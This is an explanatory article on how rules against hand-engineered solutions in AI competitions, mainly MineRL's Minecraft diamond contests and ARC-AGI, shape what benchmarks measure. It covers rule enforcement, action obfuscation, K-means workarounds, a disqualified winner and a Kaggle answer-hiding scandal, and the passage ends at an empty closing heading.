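# How competition rules against hand-engineered solutions shape what AI benchmarks measure

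## What counts as a hand-engineered solution, and why competitions restrict it

AI researchers commonly compare methods through competitions, in which entrants submit programs for a set task and a leaderboard ranks the programs by score. Many organisers want the ranking to show how well a system learns or reasons, so they limit how much entrants may write their own knowledge of the task into their programs.

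In Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things from them, an agent that learns to make a wooden pickaxe earns the same points as one whose author wrote a rule for making it. To make the pickaxe, a player must first make a crafting table, put it down, face it and choose the right command. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) points out that crafting is hard to learn because it happens so rarely, though a single if-then statement is enough to do it. The reward for the pickaxe comes at most once in a game, and only after several earlier steps have gone right, so an agent learning by trial and error needs a great deal of practice. An author can instead write one line of code: if the materials are in hand and the table is in front, craft the pickaxe.

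The second agent is a hand-engineered solution, meaning an entry whose score comes from task knowledge that people wrote into it rather than from what the system learned or worked out. Writing such fixed behaviour into the program is called hardcoding. The author's knowledge of pickaxes is an example of domain knowledge.

### Between learning and hardcoding

A benchmark is a task or set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In game competitions, the task is an environment, which is a simulated world that advances in steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. An agent's policy is how it chooses actions based on the state. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward per episode. In imitation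 learning, it fits the policy to recorded demonstrations. Both methods produce a learned agent. A symbolic bot consists of human-written rules and contains no trained neural network.

Many entries fall between these two. Reward shaping adds hand-chosen rewards to make learning easier. One example, from the *challenge rules* of AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the 2021 Minecraft contest, is a bonus for approaching tree-like objects. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) defines action shaping as changing the original set of actions to make learning easier. For example, Minecraft entrants often removed the "sneak" button and held "attack" down permanently, which helped their agents learn to gather resources. Those changes relied on the entrants knowing that in this game sneaking is useless for the task and attacking is nearly always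 useful.

In a forum thread, *Handling the action space*, an organiser of the first Minecraft contest offered a rule of thumb for what counts as hand-engineered. Entrants could alter an action *a* by a function of *a* alone, for example to make the agent always sprint. They could not alter it by a function of both the state *s* and the action *a*, because a person who decides what to do in which state has written part of the policy. Making the agent craft planks whenever the inventory holds three logs would therefore not be allowed. The test is neat, but it still allows a good deal of domain knowledge, since someone had to decide that sprinting helps.

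With language models, the same question arises about the harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A harness can be general, or its developer can fill it with advice about one particular game. As an extreme example, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the foundation's own harness, which gets a perfect score on the benchmark's public games by replaying human players' moves.

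### What a score mixes together

A leaderboard score depends on what the entrants knew, how much computing power they used, and what the system itself learned or worked out. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much each factor contributed.

Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents with one learning algorithm and changed only the available actions. In a toy task, where agents steered like a tank to reach a goal on a flat surface, those with more buttons learned more slowly. Across six Atari games, the choice of buttons made no clear difference on average, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* separating the joystick from the fire button raised the score by almost a quarter. Leaderboard readers therefore cannot subtract a standard amount for human help, because the same kind of help may raise scores a lot in one game and not at all in the next.

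Competition rules are meant to address this beforehand by holding the entrants' knowledge and computing power fixed, so that the remaining differences should come from the learning method. The rules can still allow a large amount of human knowledge. The organisers of the Minecraft contest gave every team the same recordings of human play, over 60 million pairs of states and actions, and encouraged the teams to train on them. These were raw examples, so a system still had to learn something from them. Entrants could also choose the network and the training method, and such choices can reflect insight about the task, so the rules reduce the entrants' contribution without removing it.

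### Skill and the acquisition of skill

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, built a theory around this problem in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, from skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently it becomes good at new tasks. He defined intelligence as the second. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's priors (whatever it brings to the task, including everything its developers built in), its experience (the data and practice it gets), and the generalization difficulty (roughly how far the new situations lie from anything the priors and experience cover). By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one with fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent.

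The ARC Prize foundation still uses this definition. It says that developers with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a system, which masks the system's own ability to generalise. An agent that gets the pickaxe by following if-then rules relies on its developers' priors, while one that learned to get it over billions of steps relies on experience. On this view, a ban on hardcoding and a cap on training serve the same purpose, which partly explains why the same rulebooks so often contain both.

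Under Chollet's framework, a benchmark designer should also state which priors a test assumes. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, and that some things act with a purpose. The newest version excludes letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". This is meant to give people and machines about the same starting point, so that their results can be meaningfully compared.

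Machine learning researchers normally test a system on examples that were absent from its training data. This does not prevent a developer from anticipating the kind of problem and writing a rule for it. Chollet calls the stricter requirement developer-aware generalization, meaning success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. *ARC-AGI-3* compares this to a person who walks into the foundation's testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no knowledge of the games.

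An organiser can doubt that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency and still have a reason to restrict hand-engineered solutions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, contains the objection that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" probably does not reduce to such efficiency, though one of its two speakers grants that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. If efficient learning is worth measuring at all, and skill gained from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data hides it, organisers have a reason to limit both.

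### The case for restriction and the case against

The organisers of the Minecraft contests had a more practical motive, which was to find methods that would carry over to other problems. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) observe in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier reinforcement learning contests rewarded performance in one domain, and that winning entries often needed hand-engineered features and large amounts of computing. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that contests that run for several years increasingly reward the use of domain knowledge and leave less room for new algorithms. Minecraft diamonds have no use outside the game, so an entry that is good only at finding them offers other researchers very little.

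Reproducibility was another worry. When entrants submit only a finished agent, outsiders may never see how they trained it. Its score may come from a lucky choice of starting conditions, or from undisclosed shaped rewards and engineered features, and outsiders then cannot check the claims about its algorithm.

The organisers also wanted small teams to be able to compete. In their proposal for the first contest, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, recall that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, trained on 200 years of play, and that OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, needed more than 11,000 years. Few laboratories could afford this much training. That supports limiting computing power but does little to support banning hardcoding, since a hand-written bot needs no expensive hardware. If anything, the ban makes it harder to enter. By 2021 the organisers had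 concluded that their restrictions limited active participation to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning. Kanervisto and colleagues describe how the organisers opened a second track, with almost none of the restrictions, to bring in newcomers.

The opposing view is that a solved task is solved, however the solution was built. The Minecraft organisers accept this for robotics and self-driving, where, as Guss and colleagues write, the solution is worth more than any algorithmic advance that comes from developing it. A passenger has no reason to care whether a car learned to stop at red lights or an engineer wrote the rule. The foundation behind ARC likewise calls work on better harnesses economically valuable, but doesn't count it as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. It also expects the best hand-built aids to become part of the models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this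 happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The disagreement is largely about what the task is for. When a task is a proxy for something broader, as Minecraft is for long and complicated work in general, a hand-engineered solution's score no longer indicates ability at the broader work. But a restriction only makes the product worse if people want the task done for its own sake. Allowing hand-written entries somewhere also has scientific value, because without them nobody knows how learned agents compare with the obvious alternative.

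### Three tasks and their scores

The Minecraft contests, known as MineRL, ran from 2019 to 2021 on a task called ObtainDiamond. The agent starts with no items at a random place in a randomly generated world. It sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it carries, and it acts 20 times per second of game time. An episode ends when the agent finds a diamond or dies, or after 15 minutes (18,000 steps). The agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each item on the route to the diamond.

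| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A perfect episode is thus worth 1,571 points, and one that has everything except the diamond is worth 547. The organisers made the scale steep because they wanted an agent that sometimes gets close to the diamond to outrank one that reliably gathers wood. An entry's score is its average over 100 or 200 episodes, which needs careful interpretation because very different agents can have the same average. A score of 19 could come from an agent that makes a wooden pickaxe every time and never gets any further, or from one that finds a diamond once in about 83 episodes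 and collects nothing in the rest.

A 2021 competition used NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that displays its world as text characters. To win, the hero must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, climb back out and offer the amulet to a god. The game generates new levels for every episode, and a hero who dies starts again from nothing. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into an environment for AI research in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They thought winning was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents by the in-game score, which rises with the depth the hero reaches, the enemies killed, the gold collected and the knowledge gained about potions, scrolls and wands.

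*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives 12,200 as the minimum score for a winning game and 6.98 million as the average over a sample of 20,000 human wins. Players class anything under 2,000 as a beginner's score. The gap between the minimum and the average hints at a weakness in the measure, since some experts win while deliberately keeping their score low. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore reports a separate measure of progress through the game alongside the score.

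ARC consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a transformation, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. A version 1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds and a version 2 puzzle about 300. The score in both versions is the percentage of puzzles solved.

Version 3, which appeared in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. It receives no instructions, so it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Its score, called RHAE, depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline, so a player can finish every level of a game and still score close to zero if it takes far more moves than the baseline.

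## Written bans on hardcoding and the code review behind them

The MineRL organisers began in 2019 with a written rule that an entry had to learn "without relying heavily on human domain knowledge", according to the forum post *Competition rules*. Entrants could not use a hand-written policy as a component or shape the reward with hand-written functions of the game state. They could process the agent's observations, Milani and colleagues explain, as long as they did not write those observations directly into the policy. Six of the top nine teams that year divided the work between sub-policies, each responsible for one part of the task. A team broke the rule if its program switched between them according to how many logs the agent had collected.

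The word "heavily" gave teams considerable leeway. All nine of those teams reduced the set of actions, for instance by removing ones that expert players almost never used. The 2019 rules allowed this because the cuts did not depend on the state of the game. For 2020, the organisers dropped "heavily" from the rules, and Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, announced that entrants could no longer specify actions by hand at all. The organisers still shared the code of the best 2019 entries as inspiration, but warned that it no longer conformed to the rules. The restricted track of the 2021 contest kept the wording of the rules almost unchanged.

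No entrant could follow the 2020 wording literally, since even choosing a network draws on human knowledge. Entrants had to work out from the organisers' examples what was allowed.

### The borderline cases

Most of the cases below come from the 2020 and 2021 rules, but the permitted case for actions comes from the sample programs the organisers supplied in 2020.

| Part of the entry | Allowed | Banned |
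|---|---|---|
| Reward | A "curiosity" bonus for reaching unfamiliar states | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice between sub-policies | A controller that learns when to switch | A controller that switches when the agent holds a certain item |
| Actions | Groups of similar actions that a program finds in the human recordings | A ready-made combination, such as "break a log and then place a crafting table" |
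| Observations | Acting on every second step, using the last two observations | A hand-made edge detector |

The curiosity bonus would make sense in almost any game because it rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. The tree bonus makes sense only to someone who knows that the route to a diamond starts with wood. The rules permit a controller that learns when to switch through training, but ban one in which a person decides when it switches.

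Acting on every second step is harder to judge, because the rules also banned "walk forward for 2 seconds" as a single action, and that command only repeats one button for 40 steps. But an agent that acts on every second step treats all its actions alike, whereas whoever writes the longer command has decided that walking forward in particular is worth repeating. In their report on the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues describe how the team that originally placed fourth got the same benefit within the rules by training its network to predict how many times to repeat each action. This helped because so many Minecraft tasks are repetitive.

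The rules on the contest page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, ban "Minecraft-specific techniques / domain knowledge" and give an edge detector as an example. The example fits the ban badly, because an edge detector is a standard filter that marks the boundaries between light and dark areas, and it works on photographs as well as on Minecraft. The proposal for the same contest more broadly bans any hard-coded processing of observations except frame-stacking, which means giving the agent several successive images at once. AIcrowd used the broader version in 2021. That version clearly rules out edge detectors, along with many general tools that have nothing to do with Minecraft.

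The organisers were equally strict about rewards. In *What is considered an internal reward?*, an entrant, jonchuang, argued that it seems natural to treat a prematurely ended episode as a bad outcome, as an engineer would if someone had to stop a robot wreaking havoc. An organiser replied that the contest allowed no manual reward shaping based on the environment, including shaping based on how an episode ended. The organiser cited the contest's aim of finding widely applicable methods, although knowing that premature endings are bad hardly requires specialist knowledge of Minecraft.

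A ban this broad is easier to apply, because a reviewer only has to check whether a person wrote the function, not judge how specific it is to Minecraft. Entrants could, however, use a publicly available pretrained network if it had not been trained on Minecraft data. The organisers gave the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first layers of such networks normally learn to detect edges, so the ban had the odd effect of stopping a team from writing an edge filter by hand when it could use the same filter from a pretrained network. The organisers ended the pretraining rule with "Don't abuse this", so they seem to have expected trouble with it.

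### From the FAQ to disqualification

In 2019 entrants asked many questions about the limit on domain knowledge. They asked in several different places, so the same questions kept coming up and nobody could find a single complete answer. For 2020 the organisers made one list of frequently asked questions official. Its answers overrode anything an organiser had written informally, such as in an email.

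Software did the first check, deleting large files from the submitted code so that teams could not include a network they had trained beforehand. The size limit was 4 megabytes in 2019 and 30 megabytes in 2020 and 2021. Entrants could get round it by splitting a large file into smaller ones. By 2021 the organisers had explicitly banned this, and the rule as entrants quoted it in the forum thread *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?* relied on manual review to catch it. The 2020 rules also required the organisers to run each leading team's training code and compare the resulting agent's scores with the submitted agent's. A mismatch suggested that the submitted agent had not come from that code.

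After that, people read the code of the highest-scoring teams. If they found a problem, they contacted the team, which could appeal. If the appeal failed, they removed the entry and moved on to the next one in the ranking. Kanervisto and colleagues report that in 2021 the organisers read the training and evaluation code in both rounds, asked teams for clarification in doubtful cases, and disqualified teams that had broken the rules.

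To enforce the 2019 limit on domain knowledge, which banned hardcoding, a committee had to read the code of each team's best first-round entry and look for hand-written policies. The first round had drawn more than 540 submissions, and the review took more hours than the committee had expected, though Milani and colleagues don't give a figure. They write that no other rule caused this kind of difficulty. Organisers can enforce limits on training time and the number of samples by measuring them. Hardcoding was mainly a problem in the first round. In the second, the organisers retrained the entries in an altered environment, which put programs tied to the original version at a disadvantage.

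Scores alone gave reviewers little evidence of hardcoding, because a hand-written rule that doubles a modest score leaves a result that good learning could also have produced. Scores that should have been impossible are easy to spot, and the organisers noticed several during the first round of 2019. They explained in a forum post, *Announcement*, that the cause was a loop in older versions of the game software that agents could exploit for repeated reward. They gave every team five extra submissions and decided to re-run the top entries that had used the old software.

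The code can be ambiguous too, because the rule concerns where a piece of knowledge came from. A reviewer can see that a person chose the number if a program switches sub-policies when the agent has three logs. But when a neural network does the switching, the reviewer has to trace the training code back to the examples the network learned from and check who labelled them and how.

### Splitting the task by reward

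Several teams in 2020 built entries of this second kind. They split the task into stages according to the reward the agent had accumulated.

In ObtainDiamond, an agent's total reward nearly always identifies which items it has obtained, because each item is rewarded only once and most are worth different amounts. The exceptions arise because a stick and a crafting table are each worth 4 points, and a furnace and a stone pickaxe are each worth 32. An agent with a total of 19 must have made a wooden pickaxe, so the condition "if the total has reached 19, start digging" is nearly equivalent to "if the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, start digging". The organisers' example of what a controller may not do was to change its behaviour based on whether the agent holds a certain item.

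The total doesn't reflect quantities, though, so an agent with one log has the same total as an agent with five. In *SEIHAI*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), whose team originally came second in 2020, point out that an agent needs at least three logs for a wooden pickaxe. An agent that moved on to crafting as soon as it received its first reward would fail the whole task.

In *Division of datasets based on reward*, another entrant, michael-tanaka, asked the organisers whether splitting the human recordings by reward broke the rules. The entrant planned either to train one agent on each part in turn or to train several sub-agents and have a master agent switch between them. An organiser answered that entrants could use the reward when learning from the recordings. For example, a system could learn which actions people tend to take at each level of reward and choose its own actions accordingly.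 But the organiser thought the proposal sounded like "a hard-coded meta-controller", because the entrant would set the reward thresholds by hand. AIcrowd's forum index dates the thread to December 2020.

This left only a small difference between what was legal and what was not, and at least two of the leading entries relied on it. Mao and colleagues concluded that switching between sub-policies based on reward during play would violate the rules, so they trained a scheduler on the human recordings to predict from the current state which of five sub-policies to use. The fifth-place team used ten stages, and a network predicted which stage the agent was in from the encoded state alone. Both entries learned the switching, so they seem to comply with the wording of the rule and with the organiser's answer. The organisers kept both in the standings.

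The sixth-placed entry is harder to judge. Guss and colleagues describe a component that turned cumulative reward into a label, which the high-level policy used to pick a sub-policy. If people set the boundaries between labels and the program applied them during play, this would be very close to what the organiser had objected to, but the published description does not make clear whether that was the case.

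Even where the entries were legal, human knowledge had not gone away. It had moved from the running program into the way people divided up the training data. Mao and colleagues chose their five subtasks by following Minecraft's order of items: chop trees, craft a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, craft a stone pickaxe, search for iron. They then picked a different method for each:

- For chopping trees they used reinforcement learning together with the recordings, and cut each recording off at the point where the player made planks. Later scenes of digging and crafting would have misled the agent, and they call this trick crucial to the final performance.
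- For the wooden pickaxe they trained a small network to copy human players. They removed the images from its input, since crafting depends only on what the agent is carrying, and kept only the actions that changed the inventory.
- For the stone pickaxe and the furnace they used almost no learning. The agent chose at random from a short list of relevant actions, taken from the recordings, until it had made both items.

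None of this is an if-then rule that a reviewer would look for, but someone who had never played Minecraft would have struggled to design the entry. Its score of 39.55 therefore measures both how well its components learned and how well its designers had broken down the problem.

The split wasn't enough to win by itself, either. The fifth-placed team also divided the task by reward, into twice as many stages, and scored 5.16. The third-placed team scored 13.29 with a single network that copied human players and had no separate stages. These entries differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison, and no team published a test that changed only how it split the task.

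Two entries from 2021 show how much built-in structure could vary under the same rules. The runner-up, which scored 22.97 points, added the current reward to its network's input to help it tell the stages apart, but the network still had to learn how to use that number. The fourth-placed team, which scored 10.33, cut every human recording into pieces of equal duration and trained one sub-policy on each piece. That method needs no knowledge of Minecraft's items and would work unchanged in another game.

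Guss and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their report on the 2020 competition. They write that entrants knew they would face Minecraft and that this knowledge influenced the structure of their algorithms, including the choice of hierarchical methods. They suggest requiring entries to train on a different task as well. On that task, dividing the work into trees, stone and iron would not help, though dividing it into equal lengths of time still might.

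### The disqualified winner of 2020

The first-place entry in the same report's ranking scored 72.51, and the second scored 39.55. Guss and colleagues describe the submissions in the abstract as "non-specific to the competition environment". Their evidence was that several entries still scored well after the organisers retrained them in an altered environment, and that the encoding of actions and observations had completely stopped action shaping.

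Kanervisto and colleagues report in a footnote to their paper on the 2021 contest that the organisers retroactively disqualified the first-placed entry of 2020, which had scored above 70, for breaking the rules. The footnote does not identify the rule or explain how the breach was discovered, and there appears to be no other public explanation. The disqualification probably came between February 2021, the date of a thread on the winners' announcement in AIcrowd's forum index, and November 2021, by which time Mao and colleagues were describing their own entry as first in the final.

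The entry did not necessarily contain hand-written Minecraft rules. The team described a network that learned to pick out rewarding objects, such as tree trunks, from reward signals alone, and nothing in that description is an obvious breach. The team could instead have broken the rules on pretrained networks, outside data, the sample budget or bypassing the encoding. The entry still finished first in a contest with encoded inputs and retraining. The organisers had also promised to review the finalists' code by hand in each round. If they did, they missed the breach or found it only after publishing the ranking.

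The correction changes the comparison between years. Kanervisto and colleagues say the 2021 winner, with a score of 76.97, beat the previous year's best by a large margin. That score is almost double the corrected best of 39.55, but only about 6 per cent higher than the original 72.51. The 2020 report also gives an average of 16.42 for the top nine teams in the final round, compared with 25.84 in 2019. Only seven teams scored above zero, and almost half of all their points came from the disqualified entry. Without it, the average falls to about 8.4. The original report is still the fullest account of the 2020 contest, but anyone who relies on its figures will overestimate how well agents could do under the stricter rules.

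The rules of AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, a later sister contest in Minecraft, let the organisers disqualify entrants whenever they discover cheating, "Like retractions from journals". A journal that retracts a paper normally publishes the reason. If a reason had been published for the 2020 entry, other researchers would have known whether to distrust the method or only the way the team had trained it, and later organisers would have known which of their checks had failed.

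### Hidden answers in a pet-adoption contest

Code review is harder when entrants deliberately disguise what they have done. The best-documented example comes from Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data science competitions. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a contest there that asked entrants to predict from a pet's listing how quickly someone would adopt it. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000.

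Nine months after the contest ended, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, was helping the adoption site put the winning programs to use. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, he discovered that the winning team's code contained encoded answers to the test. The team had probably collected them from Kaggle or the adoption site. Its program looked up the true answer for only one pet in ten, to avoid a suspiciously perfect score, and the team spread the lookup over many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible.

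Using stolen answers is a more blatant offence than hardcoding knowledge of Minecraft, and no entrant could have thought it was allowed. But in both cases a reviewer must find a small piece of illegitimate knowledge in a large program that otherwise does real learning. In this case, despite the near-perfect score, nobody looked closely enough for nine months. Minixhofer found the answers only because making the program work on the adoption site required understanding what each part did.

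Minixhofer thought Kaggle should require winners to publish their code. Its rules at the time required an open-source licence, which does not oblige anyone to release the program. The MineRL organisers had gone further in their 2020 proposal, which would make all teams' code public three weeks after the contest unless a team obtained an exception, for instance because it was preparing a research paper.

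## Hiding the meaning of observations and actions

A ban on hardcoding only works if reviewers can find the hardcoded parts. For 2020, the MineRL organisers also tried to make such code harder to write. Their method, which they called obfuscation, was to replace the names of Minecraft's items and commands with strings of numbers and not tell entrants what the numbers meant.

The organisers hid these meanings because of the 2019 competition, in which all nine of the top teams had cut down the set of actions by hand. Milani and colleagues write that entrants put a great deal of effort into this, so the organisers planned to remove the labels from the actions. Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, a blog post by one of the organisers, gives a different reason, which is that so many 2019 entries had split the task between sub-policies. The two reasons are related,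 since those sub-policies, according to Guss and colleagues, were small and hand-shaped and depended on knowing what particular actions and items were.

### From named commands to 64 numbers

In the labelled version of the task, the agent receives its inventory as named counts, such as three logs and no planks. It outputs named commands, including forward, attack, jump, two camera angles and the item to craft. In the encoded version, the inventory and the item in the agent's hand become a single list of 64 numbers, and the agent's command becomes a second list of 64 numbers. An entrant can no longer write "if there are three logs, craft planks", because the lists have no labels such as "logs" or "craft".

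The organisers produced the code with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder, *g*, turns an original action or observation into 64 numbers, and the decoder, *f*, turns 64 numbers back into an action or observation. The decoder converts the list of numbers an agent outputs into an ordinary Minecraft command. The organisers encoded the recordings of human players in the same way, so entrants could still learn from them.

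Training adjusts both networks to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = average over *y* of { d(*f*(*g*(*y*)), *y*) + Hinge(*g*(*y*), *Z*) } + average over *z* of { Hinge(*f*(*z*), *X*) }

Here *X* is the set of valid originals and *Z* is the box of all lists whose numbers lie between −1 and 1. The training program samples *y* from *X* and *z* uniformly from *Z*. The function d measures how much a reconstruction differs from its original. It is the squared difference for continuous quantities such as camera angles, and cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, for choices such as which item to craft. The hinge penalty is zero inside the permitted region and rises linearly outside it. For the box, it adds up how far each number is above 1 or below −1.

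A toy version with four actions and two numbers instead of 64 shows what each term does. A trained encoder might produce these codes:

| Action | Code | Uses in 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | (0.6, −0.4) | 600 |
| Attack | (−0.8, 0.4) | 340 |
| Jump | (0.1, 0.9) | 58 |
| Craft planks | (−0.2, −0.7) | 2 |

The reconstruction term, d, keeps every action available. If the encoder gave "forward" and "jump" the same code, the decoder could not distinguish them. With all four actions equally likely in training, this would add about 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes the two codes apart. The first hinge penalty keeps the codes inside the box. Moving "attack" to (−1.3, 0.4), for example, would incur a penalty of 0.3. Entrants therefore know the range to expect and can scale their networks' inputs to match.

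The second hinge penalty works in the other direction, ensuring that any point in the box decodes to an action the game accepts. For instance, Minecraft's camera angles must lie between −180 and 180 degrees, so a decoder that turned a point into 200 degrees would be penalized for the extra 20. Without this penalty, an agent trying random points could keep producing invalid actions.

The code needs at least as many numbers as the original has dimensions, or it loses some information. Guss and colleagues chose 64 numbers because that was enough for Minecraft but few enough for learning algorithms to make progress within the computing limit. They report a training error of at most one part in a trillion, so the encoding lost practically no information.

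An entrant could still have worked out some of the code by sending numbers to the game and watching the screen. To guard against this, the organisers changed the code for the final round, so a list of numbers copied from the first round would no longer have the same effect. AIcrowd's rules also prohibited any attempt to bypass the encoding.

### Recovering a list of actions

The encoding created a new problem for entrants, whose agents now had to choose a point in a 64-dimensional space instead of a set of buttons and camera angles. Mao and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions and found its performance unsatisfactory. The team NoActionWasted, which originally placed fourth in 2020, also failed when it trained agents directly on the encoded actions.

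Most of the leading teams solved this by using K-means clustering, an old method for sorting points into a chosen number of groups, on the encoded actions in the human recordings. The algorithm guesses a centre for each group, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The agent then chose from the list of centres, as it would from a list of buttons.

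In the toy example, K-means with four groups recovers the four codes exactly. It doesn't name them, but an agent that learns by trial and error or by imitation doesn't need names. If the game also had a "sneak" button that no player ever pressed, sneaking would not appear in the list. The algorithm thus discards useless buttons automatically, a step the 2019 teams had done by hand.

With three groups, however, the grouping with the lowest error merges "craft planks" with "forward", because "craft planks" appears only twice. The centre of the merged group is about (0.597, −0.401), almost identical to the code for "forward". An agent with this list can never make planks, so in ObtainDiamond it could score at most the single point for a log.

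NoActionWasted also found that some rare but important actions disappeared with too few clusters, and settled on 150. Another team, michal_opanowicz, used 120. Even common movements could go missing. In *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, karolisram (2021) told other entrants that some agents had no action for looking up.

Two teams singled out rare actions. Mao and colleagues first sorted actions by whether they changed the inventory, then divided each set into 30 clusters, so that crafting and collecting would not be grouped with thousands of steps of walking. The team MajiManji listed actions that players performed rarely but in most episodes, and its agent occasionally tried one at random. Crafting a pickaxe fits that description, although the program contained no reference to pickaxes.

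The organisers knew that entrants could cluster the actions. MineRL's *K-means exploration*, a tutorial in the contest software's documentation, shows entrants how to group 100,000 recorded actions into about 30 clusters, and recommends choosing among these clusters as a more reasonable way to explore than trying random numbers. The four sample programs supplied to entrants in 2020 also used K-means.

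### A general method or the old trick

The encoding prevented action shaping by hand, but Guss and colleagues overstate its effect when they conclude that it "completely prevented" action shaping. The term covers any change to the set of actions that makes learning easier, including K-means clustering.

The source of the shorter list matters for the contest. In 2019, entrants decided which buttons were useful in Minecraft, and their list would have been no help in another game. K-means derives the list from recorded behaviour, so the same program could run on recordings of any game. It also had to cope with a new encoding in the final round, when entrants could not adjust the result by hand. It needs recordings of competent players, but MineRL was set up to encourage methods that learn from such recordings. In its basic form, K-means therefore seems to be the kind of general method the organisers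 wanted.

The case is weaker for some of the choices that entrants made around it. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry of 2021, when the organisers kept the encoding in the restricted track. The team ran K-means separately for each stage of the task, with 64 clusters for chopping trees, 10 for digging stone, 5 for making a wooden pickaxe and only 3 for the furnace and the iron pickaxe. A list of three left the agent very little to learn, and at the furnace stage the team found that choosing among the three at random worked about as well as its trained method.

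Entrants also knew what kind of information the encoded observations contained, though not what each number stood for. The runner-up in 2021 gave extra weight in training to moments when the encoded observation changed sharply. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that the team knew the numbers represented the inventory and the item in the agent's hand, so a large change probably meant that the player had just made or collected something. Mao and colleagues used the same knowledge when they sorted actions by their effect on the inventory. Both techniques would work in many other games with an inventory, but they are more specific than K-means alone.

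The encoding also made the task harder in a way unrelated to Minecraft. Milani and colleagues had originally proposed a random one-to-one mapping of the actions. If this had only shuffled the buttons, agents would have lost the names but could still have chosen from a list. With the autoencoder, an entry's score depended partly on how well it could turn 64 continuous numbers back into a usable set of choices. A team with a good learning algorithm could therefore do badly just because its clustering was poor.

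### Scores before and after

Scores fell sharply in 2020. These are the averages for the top nine places:

| Round | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31.77 | 8.13 |
| Round 2, as published | 25.84 | 16.42 |
| Round 2, without the disqualified entry | 25.84 | 8.36 |

The last row leaves out the entry that was later disqualified and divides the other teams' 75.25 points by the same nine places. Three of those places are zeros, so the average partly reflects how few entries worked at all. But the best six entries also averaged only 12.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the best six of the previous year.

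The correction also affects the results of the 2020 contest itself. In the published figures, the average score doubles between the first round and the second, when the organisers retrained the entries in an altered environment. Without the disqualified entry, the average hardly changes. Mao and colleagues, who had added two components to their entry between the rounds, earned more than half of the remaining points.

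Lin and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the harder settings of 2020, and mention obfuscation in particular. Obfuscation very likely contributed, given how badly agents did when teams trained them directly on the encoded actions. But in the same year the organisers also tightened the written ban on hand-specified actions and cut the training time from six days to four. The number of teams rose from 47 to 95, while submissions fell from 662 to 513, a drop that Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic. The organisers also averaged scores over 200 episodes instead of 100, which makes an average more precise but should not lower it.

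None of the organisers' three reports isolates the effect of the encoding, which would require training the same entry with and without it. The 2021 contest had a track with readable actions, where scores were far higher, but that track also lifted nearly all the other restrictions.

High scores were still possible with the encoding in 2021. The winner scored 76.97, above the best 2019 score of 61.61, even though the 2019 entrants could see what every action meant. But the runner-up scored only 22.97, which would have placed fifth in 2019.

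### What entrants could still read

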